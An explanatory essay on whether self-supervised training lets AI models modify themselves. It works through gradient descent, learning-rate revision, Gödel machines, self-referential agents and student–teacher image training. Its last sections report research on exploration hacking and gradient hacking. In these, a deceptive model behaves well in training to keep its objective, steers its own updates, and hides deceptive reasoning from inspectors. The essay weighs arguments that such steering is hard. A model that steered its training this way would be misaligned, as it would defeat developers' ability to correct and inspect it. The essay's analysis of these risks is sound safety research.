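# Does self-supervised learning give AI models any real capacity for self-modification?

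## What happens when a model trains on self-supervised data?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. A training program hides part of each item, runs the network to predict the hidden part, and compares the prediction with the original. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained this way to predict the next word in texts totalling trillions of words. Other techniques come later, but in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes them mostly as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data.

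Training changes the network a great deal, but the network may not be changing itself. Self-modification occurs when a system selects or computes a lasting change to itself. Whether ordinary training involves self-modification depends on what each component does.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. Text goes in as numbers, the formula combines them with a stock of stored numbers, and other numbers come out. The stored numbers are the weights, also called parameters, and they are what training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and its training text came to more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook that its authors publish as a running draft. (A token is a word or a piece of a word. The difference matters little for what follows.)

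Given the start of a text, a language model produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Higher scores become higher probabilities, and the probabilities always add up to 1.

The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives the first three words, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to "chocolate". A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss rises steeply as the probability of the correct word approaches zero. Pretraining reduces the average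 loss over many words, called the cross-entropy loss.

Gradient descent does the pushing. For each weight, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The program then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the move. The optimizer is the software that applies this rule, or a refinement of it, to all the weights at once.

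### One training step

Suppose the training program draws a passage containing the words "so long and thanks for all". It feeds the first five words to the network, which gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The program looks up the actual next word, "all", and computes the loss as −ln 0.44, or 0.82. Backpropagation works backwards through the formula to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The optimizer then overwrites the old weights with new ones.

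The program then moves on to the next position. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, it discards the model's prediction and continues with the true text. If the model had rated "the" as the most likely next word, that "the" would not be added to the training data. This is called teacher forcing, and it matters for self-modification because it means the model's guesses have no effect on the text it is given next.

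Real training runs average the loss over many passages before each weight update. In the pretraining run that *Closing the Loop* (2026) documents, each of 64 processors handled 8 passages of 4,096 tokens at a time, so each update used the average loss over 2,097,152 tokens.

The arithmetic is easier to see with a vocabulary of three words, "tea", "milk" and "rain". Suppose the next word in the text is "tea" and all three scores start at 0. Because the scores are equal, each word gets a probability of 1/3, and the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. For this kind of loss, the slope on each score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others. Suppose training then takes one step directly on the scores, at a learning rate of 0.3.

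| Word | Score before | Probability before | Slope | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea (correct) | 0 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| milk | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| rain | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.1 | 0.30 |

The loss falls from 1.10 to 0.91. A second step on the same example would raise the probability of "tea" to 0.47 and lower the loss to 0.76.

Unlike the toy model, a real network does not store its scores. It computes them from the weights each time, so the program has to trace the slopes back to those weights and adjust them instead. Because the same weights also produce the predictions for all the other text, developers keep the steps small. A learning rate of 3 would take the toy model to a probability of 0.91 in one step, but in a real network a large step that improves predictions for one batch of text can worsen them for the rest.

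### Who decides what

Somebody has to choose the data, objective, update rule, settings and stopping point for self-supervised training. In published training runs, developers choose all five.

Data selection is a large part of the work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers at the Allen Institute for AI collected about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for the Olmo 3 family of models and built a training mix of about 6 trillion from it. They removed duplicates, repeated the passages they rated as high in quality, and trained small trial models to guide their decisions about the large one. Software does much of the sorting in projects like this. Jurafsky and Martin describe quality filters that are trained classifiers and score each document. These filters are separate programs chosen by the developers, and the network being trained has no part in the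 filtering.

The training code contains formulas for the objective, which is to lower the average loss on the next token, and for the update rule. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) records that the developers trained this language model with AdamW, a popular refinement of gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's recent slopes and uses them to give each weight its own step size. The formula for these adjustments stays the same throughout training, and the developers chose its constants. They also chose the schedule for the learning rate, which rose to 0.0004 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed level for a long period, and declined at the end. Under these settings, the loss fell to roughly 1.7 over 7.1 trillion tokens, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the correct token.

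Developers do sometimes change the settings in response to how training is going. The developers of MiniLingua, a small model for European languages, held the learning rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps. Improvement had slowed by then, so the developers, rather than the network itself, cut the rate to 0.0005 (*MiniLingua*, 2025).

The run in *Closing the Loop* was set to stop after 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens, which was 9% of a single pass through the available text. Ettinger and colleagues used evaluations to guide when to stop. Late in the training of their 32-billion-parameter model, they did two runs in parallel, merged the results, and tested the candidates before choosing the final version.

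The network's current weights affect the size of each change. A model that already gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 gets a slope of −0.1 on that score, whereas the untrained model got −0.67. But the network does not select the change, just as a ball on a hillside does not select its next position, even though that position depends on where the ball is now.

Self-supervised training would count as self-modification if the system were defined to include the training program, because the system would then compute its own changes. Under that definition, a spreadsheet macro that fits a straight line to sales figures by repeated correction would also qualify, since it computes changes to its own stored numbers. The term would cover nearly every program that fits a model to data, so it would no longer help to tell one kind of AI system from another.

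### What the "self" refers to

A model can also train by masked prediction instead of predicting the next word. The program blanks out words in a text, and the network fills them in from the context on both sides. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, gives the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna." To fill in the blanks well, a model has to learn that lions chase antelope in the savanna and that cats chase mice in the kitchen.

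Images allow similar puzzles. Krishna and Kamath (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, describe the common recipe in three steps: take the original data, remove or obscure some information, and train the model to recover the original. The program can remove the colour from a photograph, cut a hole in it, or rotate it and have the network work out the rotation. Other methods skip reconstruction. The program makes two distorted versions of one picture, and training pushes the network to produce nearly the same output for both. The network can meet this objective by giving the same output for every picture, a known failure that Meta AI calls collapse. One remedy is to add pairs of different pictures and push their outputs apart. Some other remedies build the target from a network's own outputs, which makes the division of labour somewhat less clear, though developers still write the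 rule that turns outputs into targets.

"Self-supervised" means that the target the model learns to predict is ordinarily already in the data. In supervised learning, people label the examples, marking a photograph as showing a cow or a review as negative. In self-supervised learning on text, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision". Meta AI rejects the older name, "unsupervised learning", as misleading, because a model that predicts every hidden piece of its input gets far more feedback than one that gets a single label per example.

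In self-supervised learning, a few lines of code set the model's exercises by shifting a text along by one position or blanking out some of its words. This removes the need for annotators to write labels, but developers still make every choice they made before. The name can wrongly suggest that the model directs its own learning, and so can some phrases in the technical literature, if taken literally. The review *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) defines the method as one where models learn from unlabelled data by "generating their own surrogate labels", and only the next sentence makes clear that the signal comes from the data. Jurafsky and Martin at one point call language models "self-trained".

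### From pretraining to a finished model

Next-word training on a huge corpus is only the first phase, called pretraining, and the resulting model is awkward to use. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That response is a plausible continuation of the text, but it doesn't answer the request.

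The phases that fix this are together called post-training, and Jurafsky and Martin describe three. In instruction tuning, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of requests paired with good responses. It still predicts one token after another, but somebody has assembled the examples to teach a particular behaviour, and only the response counts towards the loss. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response. In the last phase, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works through problems with checkable answers, such as sums, and is updated using a reward for correct results. The model's own output feeds into its training in this phase, so it influences its updates more than it does in pretraining.

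According to Raschka, pretraining usually gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Pretraining can still take most of the computing time. Ettinger and colleagues report that base training of their largest model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9 days. They also ran the post-training stages several times to try different learning rates and other settings.

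After training, the weights of most deployed language models stop changing. When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the software runs only the first half of the training step, using the text to compute probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. There is no true next word to compare the output with, so there is no loss to compute, and no optimizer is running to update the weights. The model may still pick up a pattern from examples in the conversation, but as Jurafsky and Martin write, "When the conversation ends, whatever was learned has vanished". Some systems keep updating weights during use, but developers have to build that in. Otherwise the weights stay the same until the developers train the model further or replace it.

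## How does updating weights differ from revising a learning procedure?

In ordinary training, developers choose the procedure and a program then changes the weights. One line sums up the arrangement:

new weights = U(old weights, data; settings)

U is the update rule, such as gradient descent, and the learning rate is one of the settings. Each time the program applies U, it changes the weights but leaves U as the developers wrote it.

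The learning procedure includes the update rule U, the objective that the gradients are computed from, the settings, and the rule that selects the data. Revising the procedure means changing any of these.

### One weight, two learning rates

Take a model with a single weight, w, and a loss of (w − 3)². The best value of w is 3. Training starts at w = 0, so the error, meaning the distance from 3, is 3. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 3), and at a learning rate of 0.1 each step is

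new w = w − 0.1 × 2(w − 3)

Subtracting 3 from both sides shows that the new error is 0.8 times the old one, so the error goes 3, 2.4, 1.92. The steps get smaller as w approaches 3 (0.6, then 0.48), so each change to the weight affects the next. But the factor is still 0.8, because the procedure is the same.

Now suppose the system switches to a learning rate of 0.4 after the first step. The factor becomes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

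| Step | Error, rate 0.1 throughout | Error, rate 0.4 from step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.10 |

After step 1, both runs have the same weight, 0.6, and would make the same predictions. They differ only in how they will learn from there.

A revision can also make learning worse. A learning rate of 0.5 would reach the answer in one step, but a rate of 1.1 multiplies the error by −1.2 at each step, so w overshoots by increasing amounts.

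### What chose the switch?

A developer watching the loss might have changed the learning rate, as the MiniLingua developers did when they cut theirs. A fixed rule could also change it. *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) adjusts the learning rate itself by gradient descent. This requires the slope of the loss with respect to the learning rate, which comes from multiplying each weight's current slope by its previous one and adding up the results. If successive slopes point the same way, the steps have been too small and the method raises the rate.

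In the example, the first two slopes are −6 and −4.8, and their product is 28.8. The method needs a second learning rate to adjust the first. If the second rate is 0.01, the first rises by 0.288 to 0.388, and the next step cuts the error from 2.4 to about 0.54, nearly as good as the switch to 0.4.

Developers chose the rule and the 0.01, though not the 0.388. A third optimizer could tune the 0.01, and a fourth could tune the third. *Gradient Descent* (2019) implements such stacks of optimizers, following an earlier prediction that taller stacks would be less sensitive to the number set at the top. That would save developers some work, but they would still have to choose that number.

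*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes the same regress in meta-learning, where a machine searches for learning algorithms. Researchers no longer design the learning algorithm, but they have to design the algorithm that finds it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the problem for AI agents, which are programs that act through a language model. If a fixed "meta agent" improves the agent, the meta agent's design limits the improvements, and adding a meta-meta agent only moves the limit up a level. Some fixed rule remains at the top unless the system can rewrite that rule too.

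Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, put the two cases into equations. Write π for the way an agent solves problems, I for its learning algorithm, r for its score and g for its goal. With a fixed learning algorithm,

next π = I(π, r)

and with one that can rewrite itself,

(next π, next I) = I(π, I, r, g)

In the self-rewriting case, I is among its own inputs and outputs, so no separate rule has to sit above it.

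*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that one unchanging machine can simulate a system that keeps rewriting its own improver, provided that a computer can carry out each rewrite. In the same way, a Python program can rewrite itself extensively while the interpreter that runs it stays the same. Self-rewriting alone therefore cannot extend the range of problems that the whole system could solve given unlimited time. Lu adds that this does not limit practical improvement. A system that keeps storing answers can get faster on more and more questions indefinitely, even though its original, slower program could have worked out every one of them.

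### Four tests

Claims about self-modification are easier to compare with four questions in hand.

- **What changes?** It could be the weights, a setting, the update rule, the code around the model, or only the contents of a temporary memory.
- **Who selects the change?** The candidates are a developer, a fixed rule that a developer wrote, and the model itself.
- **Does it last?** Some changes vanish at the end of a conversation or a training run.
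- **Does it alter later learning?** Every weight update gives later learning a new starting point. To pass this test, a change has to affect how the system learns from there, as the switch to 0.4 did.

| Case | What changes | Who selects it | Does it last? | Alters later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Weights | A fixed rule | Yes | Only the starting point |
| A developer cuts the learning rate | A setting | The developer | Until the next change | Yes |
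| Hypergradient descent | Weights and learning rate | Fixed rules | Weights yes, rate for the run | Yes |

A system can revise its own learning procedure and still depend on a person to help choose which revisions to keep. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving heuristics as code that it could edit and test, so it changed how it made later discoveries. But according to Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and did much of the selecting by pruning heuristics that were leading nowhere.

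The tests are also useful because researchers use the vocabulary loosely. Ren and colleagues formally define self-improvement as an update that a system induces in itself, including an update to its weights. In their history of the field, however, they reserve "true self-improvement" for systems that inspect and rewrite their own logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. A model that produced its own training data for a fixed optimizer could meet the formal definition without meeting the stricter one.

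### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts software that changes itself into three levels:

1. Self-modification changes the code without improving it. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection and go on doing exactly what they did before. (Elsewhere the word also covers changes that do improve the system.)
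2. Weak self-improvement makes the software better at its task while the basic method stays much the same. Gains come quickly at first and then dry up.
3. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement makes each version better at producing the next one. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt the scheme and distinguish weak from strong by whether the improvement mechanism has itself improved. They place nearly all current language models and agents at the weak level, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

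That line is easier to cross than Yampolskiy's description suggests. In his 2015 account, a truly recursive system would keep making significant and increasingly large improvements. He guesses that a program that speeds up other programs, if run repeatedly on its own code, might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. It would have improved the code that makes the improvements, but the gains would still stop. A claim of "recursive self-improvement" could mean that a system improved its own improvement process once or that it keeps doing so, and the two claims need separate evidence.

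### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical system that can change even its top-level learning algorithm. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with two pieces of software: a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function is a formula for the goal, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, looking for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that

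utility of running this rewrite now > utility of carrying on without it

Once it has such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of that inequality, the value of carrying on, includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given the utility function and assuming that the axioms are consistent. This also removes the regress, because a proof about the rest of the machine's life already covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so no higher level is needed to approve it.

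Some of these proofs could be easy. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worth making without calculating either utility exactly.

The Gödel machine does about as well on the four tests as a system can. It can change all of its software and selects the changes itself, and those changes last and can alter how it learns. People still supply the initial axioms and utility function. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one. It cannot rewrite its hardware's operating rules, clock or input channel.

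The proof search can take an impractical amount of computation. Initially, the machine divides its time among proof-generating programs, and a program's share falls steeply with its length. With ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰, so the search budget has to reach 10²⁰ steps before that program runs for even one. Schmidhuber's efficiency guarantee treats this factor as a constant, which is mathematically valid but doesn't make the search practical. The machine also has to pass over any change that it cannot prove to be an improvement with the time and axioms it has. A better theorem prover would shorten the search but could not make up for missing axioms, and it is hard to see which axioms would let anyone prove that a new training recipe will make a chatbot more useful.

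### Does a self-modifying system need a description of itself?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang try to prove that it does, at least if the system is to have full control over its own code. They define a property called complete directed self-modification, which a system has if, for every region of its source code and any prescribed content, it can compute and carry out an edit that writes that content there. The system must work from its current source and any outside inputs, leave every other region unchanged, and keep the same ability afterwards.

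If a system makes an edit that changes nothing, its successor must be an exact copy of itself, so the system must be able to output its own complete source code. A finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, because the part would be shorter than the whole. The system must therefore hold a compact description of itself and machinery that expands that description into the full code.

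A quine is a program that prints its own source code. It avoids circularity by storing a template as data and using it twice, once as the text to print and once to fill the gap in that text. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that programs can also compute with their own source code.

Yampolskiy raises the objection that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, then more memory to model that model, and so on without end. Quines also answer part of this objection, because a quine fits a complete description of itself into a finite space. Fully simulating its own behaviour is harder for a program, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang have their programs simulate themselves for only a limited number of steps.

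Their proof rests on two assumptions, each of which closes an escape route:

- **Self-containment.** Nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code. If an operator feeds a model its own weights, the model does not need an internal description. The proof excludes this case because the system would still depend on outside help.
- **Directedness.** The system computes each change. Random mutation can alter any region without a self-description, but then the system has not chosen the change. Outside rewards are allowed, since a reward can help to select an edit without giving the system access to its code.

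Under these assumptions, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that complete directed self-modification requires a self-description. They also prove a converse: a program built around the right kind of self-description can reach any source code through a finite series of changes to itself. Such a program can therefore rewrite any safety rule written into it, so a permanent rule must be stored where the program cannot write.

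The step from "can make every edit" to "can produce its whole source" looks weaker than the rest. It holds in their model because each version writes out the complete text of its successor, which then runs. But a program that edits itself in place doesn't need to produce its whole source. If it can write to any address in its memory, it could change one region without ever reading the others. Self-knowledge matters more for working out which edit would help, but the definition takes the edit as given.

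Rice's theorem, another classical result, limits any procedure for judging edits. Suppose a program is good if its performance reaches some threshold, and performance depends only on what the program computes. Then no procedure can correctly sort all programs into good and bad, unless all programs are good or all are bad. For example, a rewrite could first run some unrelated program and perform excellently if that program ever finishes. Deciding whether the rewrite is an improvement then requires deciding whether the unrelated program finishes, which no general method can do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that improvement is undecidable in general.

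### From programs to neural networks

A neural network running on a computer counts as a program under these theorems. Lu treats the weights, the training code and the stored examples as parts of one finite description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang are more doubtful about a language model on its own. They argue that because its weights are numerical rather than symbolic, any self-description could only be approximate, and the errors would build up over repeated changes.

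That claim seems too strong if it is about the weights, which a computer stores as bits and can copy exactly. It is more convincing if it is about what a network can represent while it is running. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that a model has far too many weights to fit in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. At one weight per token, a million-token window would hold about one in every 400,000 of Llama 3.1 405B's weights.

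Whether a system has a complete description of itself therefore depends on what we count as part of the system. A network with no access to its weight file has no such description. If the system includes the file and code that can read and write it, the description is on the disk. Agents already work this way with their own code. Gödel Agent, for example, reads its program from the computer's memory while it runs. But as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note, it cannot rewrite the language model that the program calls.

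A system also doesn't need a self-description to improve. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network that has no description of itself, because backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. The theorem concerns a system that can make any change to itself without outside help, which is much harder than making some useful changes.

The undecidability result is even less of an obstacle in particular cases. In the example with one weight, arithmetic settles whether 0.4 beats 0.1. Schmidhuber similarly replies that Rice's theorem covers functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. A standard network with a maximum input length has finitely many inputs and takes a predictable amount of time on each, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice, a vocabulary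 of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so developers test a sample and hope the rest is similar, which is a problem of statistics more than of computability.

### Partial self-models and empirical tests

Many researchers think that a reasonably good partial self-model, combined with testing, is enough. Yampolskiy cites Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who hold that self-programming must proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable. Schmidhuber had earlier worked on such a method, the success-story algorithm, which lets a learner modify itself and later undoes changes that did not lead to faster gains in reward. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also fall back on testing over a limited number of steps, and they discuss partial self-models such as a "self-card" on which a system records its abilities and failures. They worry that a system guided by a partial model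 will overlook whatever the model leaves out.

Tests can be misleading. Lu gives the example of a learner trying to identify a hidden rule about numbers written in binary. One candidate rule outputs 1 when the last two digits differ, and another outputs the third digit from the end. Both give 0, 1 and 1 for the inputs 3, 5 and 6, so a learner could pass all three tests with the wrong rule, though testing the input 1 would expose the mistake.

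How often a learner can safely stop consulting a teacher depends on how it tests itself and on whether it needs certainty or only a low error rate. Lu simulated learners that had to decide when to stop. In one setting, learners that stopped once their predictions settled exceeded the permitted 2% error rate in 193 of 600 trials. In another setting, where unusual inputs were rarer, learners that checked themselves on fresh examples could stop in about 91% of trials, with an average error of 0.3%, and none exceeded the limit. With the same kind of inputs, learners that waited for certainty could stop in only 5% of trials.

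*Hyperagents* offers more direct evidence that testing can support changes to the improver. Its agents are Python programs built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. One part of the program does the task and another rewrites the program, including itself. The system runs each new version on sample tasks and records the score, with no proof required. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared this setup with one whose rewriting part never changed, running each five times for 100 rounds.

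| Task | Starting score | Fixed rewriter | Editable rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether conferences accepted papers | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Designing rewards for a simulated robot | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

These are median scores on tasks held back for the final evaluation. The zeros exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the starting agent failed at predicting acceptances by giving answers in the wrong format. Still, the editable version did significantly better on both tasks, so making the improver editable seems to have helped, even without a proof or a complete self-model. The editable version did not clearly beat an older system whose improvement instructions people had customised for each task. That system scored 0.59 and 0.35, and the differences were not statistically significant.

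In the main experiments, the researchers also fixed the language model, the scoring procedure, and the rule for choosing which version to build on next. In some preliminary experiments, they let the system change that rule, but the scoring procedure stayed fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

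## Can a model influence its own updates during training?

In next-word prediction, the targets come straight from the text. Some methods for training image networks instead build the targets from a network's own outputs, so the network affects what it learns next. These methods usually keep two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. The training program makes two distorted versions of a picture, gives one to each copy, and runs gradient descent on the student so that its output predicts the teacher's. It does not run gradient descent on the teacher. After each step, it moves every weight in the teacher slightly towards the matching weight in the student:

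new teacher = m × old teacher + (1 − m) × student

If m is 0.99, a teacher weight of 1 and a student weight of 2 give a new teacher weight of 1.01. The teacher is therefore a running average of past students, and the student trains on targets that its earlier versions helped produce.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced a well-known version, BYOL, in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. The idea came from an odd result on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They scored each network by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its outputs. A network with random weights scored 1.4%, but a second network trained only to predict the first one's outputs scored 18.8%. This suggested using the second network to build a better prediction target, then repeating the process. BYOL does this a little at every training step, and it reached 72.5% after 300 passes through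 the data.

### Why don't both networks settle on one answer?

If both networks give the same output for every picture, the student always predicts the teacher's output correctly. Whether training collapses this way depends heavily on how researchers build the teacher. Grill and colleagues compared several teachers for BYOL, and Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) did the same for a related method, DINO, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*.

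| Teacher | BYOL accuracy | DINO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random network that never changes | 18.8% | – |
| Exact copy of the current student | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Student from the previous pass through the data | – | 66.6% |
| Running average of past students | 72.5% | 72.8% |

The two columns use different networks and classifiers, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Guessing would score 0.1%.

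BYOL also needs a predictor, a small extra network on top of the student only. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Grill and colleagues think collapse remains possible in BYOL but is unstable, so small disturbances move training away from it. They suspect that the teacher changes slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. In support of this, accuracy was 0.3% when they removed the averaged teacher, but 66.5% when they also raised the predictor's learning rate.

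DINO has no predictor. The program subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs so that no single output dominates for every picture, and it sharpens the outputs so that they don't all become equal. Caron and colleagues found that leaving out either step led to collapse.

The loop can still go wrong while the loss is falling. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) documents a run in which the loss fell steadily, but from around the 1,000th pass the student's features became less varied and less useful for classification. The teacher was following the student towards less informative outputs, which were easier to match. The paper's main method guards against this by taking targets from several layers instead of one. *CAPE* (2026) reports a quick collapse in a model meant to predict the effects of actions. The researchers suspect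 that the network learned to ignore the action and match its slowly changing teacher with a nearly constant output.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a teacher network with 6.7 billion weights. After about 200,000 training steps, the network kept improving at classifying whole pictures but got worse at outlining the objects in them. The developers added a loss term, Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches of a picture close to those in an earlier teacher. The score on one outlining benchmark rose from 50.3 to 55.7. The developers were using an earlier version of the model to correct a later one, and they chose which version to use. They tried teachers from 100,000, 200,000 and 1 million steps, and the latest one made performance worse.

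Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, removed the teacher. A penalty called SIGReg pushes the network's outputs to spread evenly in all directions, which a constant output cannot do. But Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the penalty can miss partial collapse. They optimised batches of 64-number outputs that varied in only 32 directions, and the statistical test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of the batches. Their replacement penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. *PEIRA* (2026) proves that no collapsed state is stable under its own objective.

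BYOL and DINO have real feedback, because the student's weights affect its later targets. This is a little more influence than a model has in ordinary pretraining, where an update changes only the starting point for later learning. But a fixed rule still turns outputs into targets. In BYOL's main runs, the momentum coefficient m rises from 0.996 to 1 on a schedule the researchers set beforehand, and the student's outputs can't change that schedule or the loss function.

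### What can a language model affect?

Next-word pretraining lacks even this loop, because teacher forcing keeps the model's predictions out of the text it trains on. The model can influence an update only through the gradient calculation. For each word in the vocabulary, the program computes

(probability − target) × effect of the weight on the word's score

and the sum over all the words is the slope for that weight. The target comes from the text, but the other two quantities depend on what the network computes. If part of the network is inactive on a passage, the weights leading out of that part have no effect on the scores, and the passage doesn't change them.

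The same text can therefore teach different things to a model in different internal states. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) studies two training methods that seem to depend on this. In both, developers induce a bad trait during training, which helps protect the model against acquiring it. They choose either an instruction to put in the prompt or numbers to add to the model's internal activity. The formula suggests one possible reason this works. If the instruction already makes the unwanted words likely, their probability is close to the target and the slope is small. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) offers a similar explanation for some of its results.

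A model has much more influence when it trains on its own samples, as in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model uses a particular method in only 1% of its attempts at a problem. In 1,000 attempts, the training program will score that method only about 10 times, and if the model never tries it, no reward can reinforce it. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, uses a fixed set of examples, as *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* points out. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues study whether language models can influence the outcome of reinforcement learning by strategically changing which actions they try. Some systems go further and have a model write training data on purpose.

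A model can influence its updates in this way without choosing to, just as a tennis player who avoids backhands gets little practice at them, whether or not they intend to.

### Gradient hacking

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raised the possibility in a footnote that a model could use its internal activity to steer its own updates. The paper is about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, possibly not the one that the developers trained them on. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might behave well during training only to keep training from changing its objective.

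In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) describes how such a model might go further by making its performance depend on its objective staying the same. Changing the objective would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would avoid the change. The model wouldn't need access to the training code or the weight file, because the loss already depends on what the model computes. Hubinger worries that a model could steer its training toward a version that still behaves badly but no longer contains deceptive reasoning for inspectors to find. He proposes inspecting models throughout training instead of only at the end.

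If this worked, it would be self-modification in a strong sense, because the model would be choosing which lasting changes training made to it. But there are good reasons to doubt that it would. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that gradient descent adjusts every weight that affects the loss, including those that implement the protective mechanism. Gradient descent also uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a sudden failure that would occur only after larger weight changes has no effect on the update.

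The earlier example with one weight shows why. The loss is (w − 3)², the learning rate is 0.1, and w starts at 0. Suppose some mechanism adds a penalty of 100 whenever w goes above 1. At w = 0.6 the slope is −4.8, the same as without the penalty, so the next step takes w to 1.08 and triggers the penalty. The slope there is −3.84, also the same as without the penalty, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its slope. Gradient descent therefore keeps moving w towards 3.

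A penalty that grows gradually does affect the slope. Ngo (2021), in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, accepts that it could hold a trait in place for a while, but only if the model keeps failing in small ways. Gradient descent then has a reason to weaken whatever causes the failures. Let the loss be

(w − 3)² + c²w

where c is the strength of the protective mechanism. At c = 2, the best value of w is 1 instead of 3, so the mechanism works as long as c stays put. But c is a weight too, and a smaller c would lower the loss. If gradient descent adjusts both, starting from w = 1 and c = 2, then after ten steps c has fallen to about 0.03 and w has risen to about 2.6. The mechanism could hold w back only by raising the loss, and gradient descent removes whatever raises the loss.

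Hubinger replied that a deceptive model might already have an almost perfect loss. Training would then put no pressure on its objective beyond random drift, and a gradual penalty could hold off that drift with little downside. Ngo doubts that this situation matters much, because developers can keep setting harder tasks. In next-word prediction, the loss never gets close to 0 because text is partly unpredictable. Even so, training puts pressure on the model only if some small change to the weights would lower the average loss.

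Neither Ngo nor Conjecture rules out gradient hacking entirely. Ngo finds it more plausible when something persists between training episodes than when everything resets. Conjecture acknowledges that real training software differs from ideal gradient descent in ways that might allow it, but argues that developers could check for most of them.

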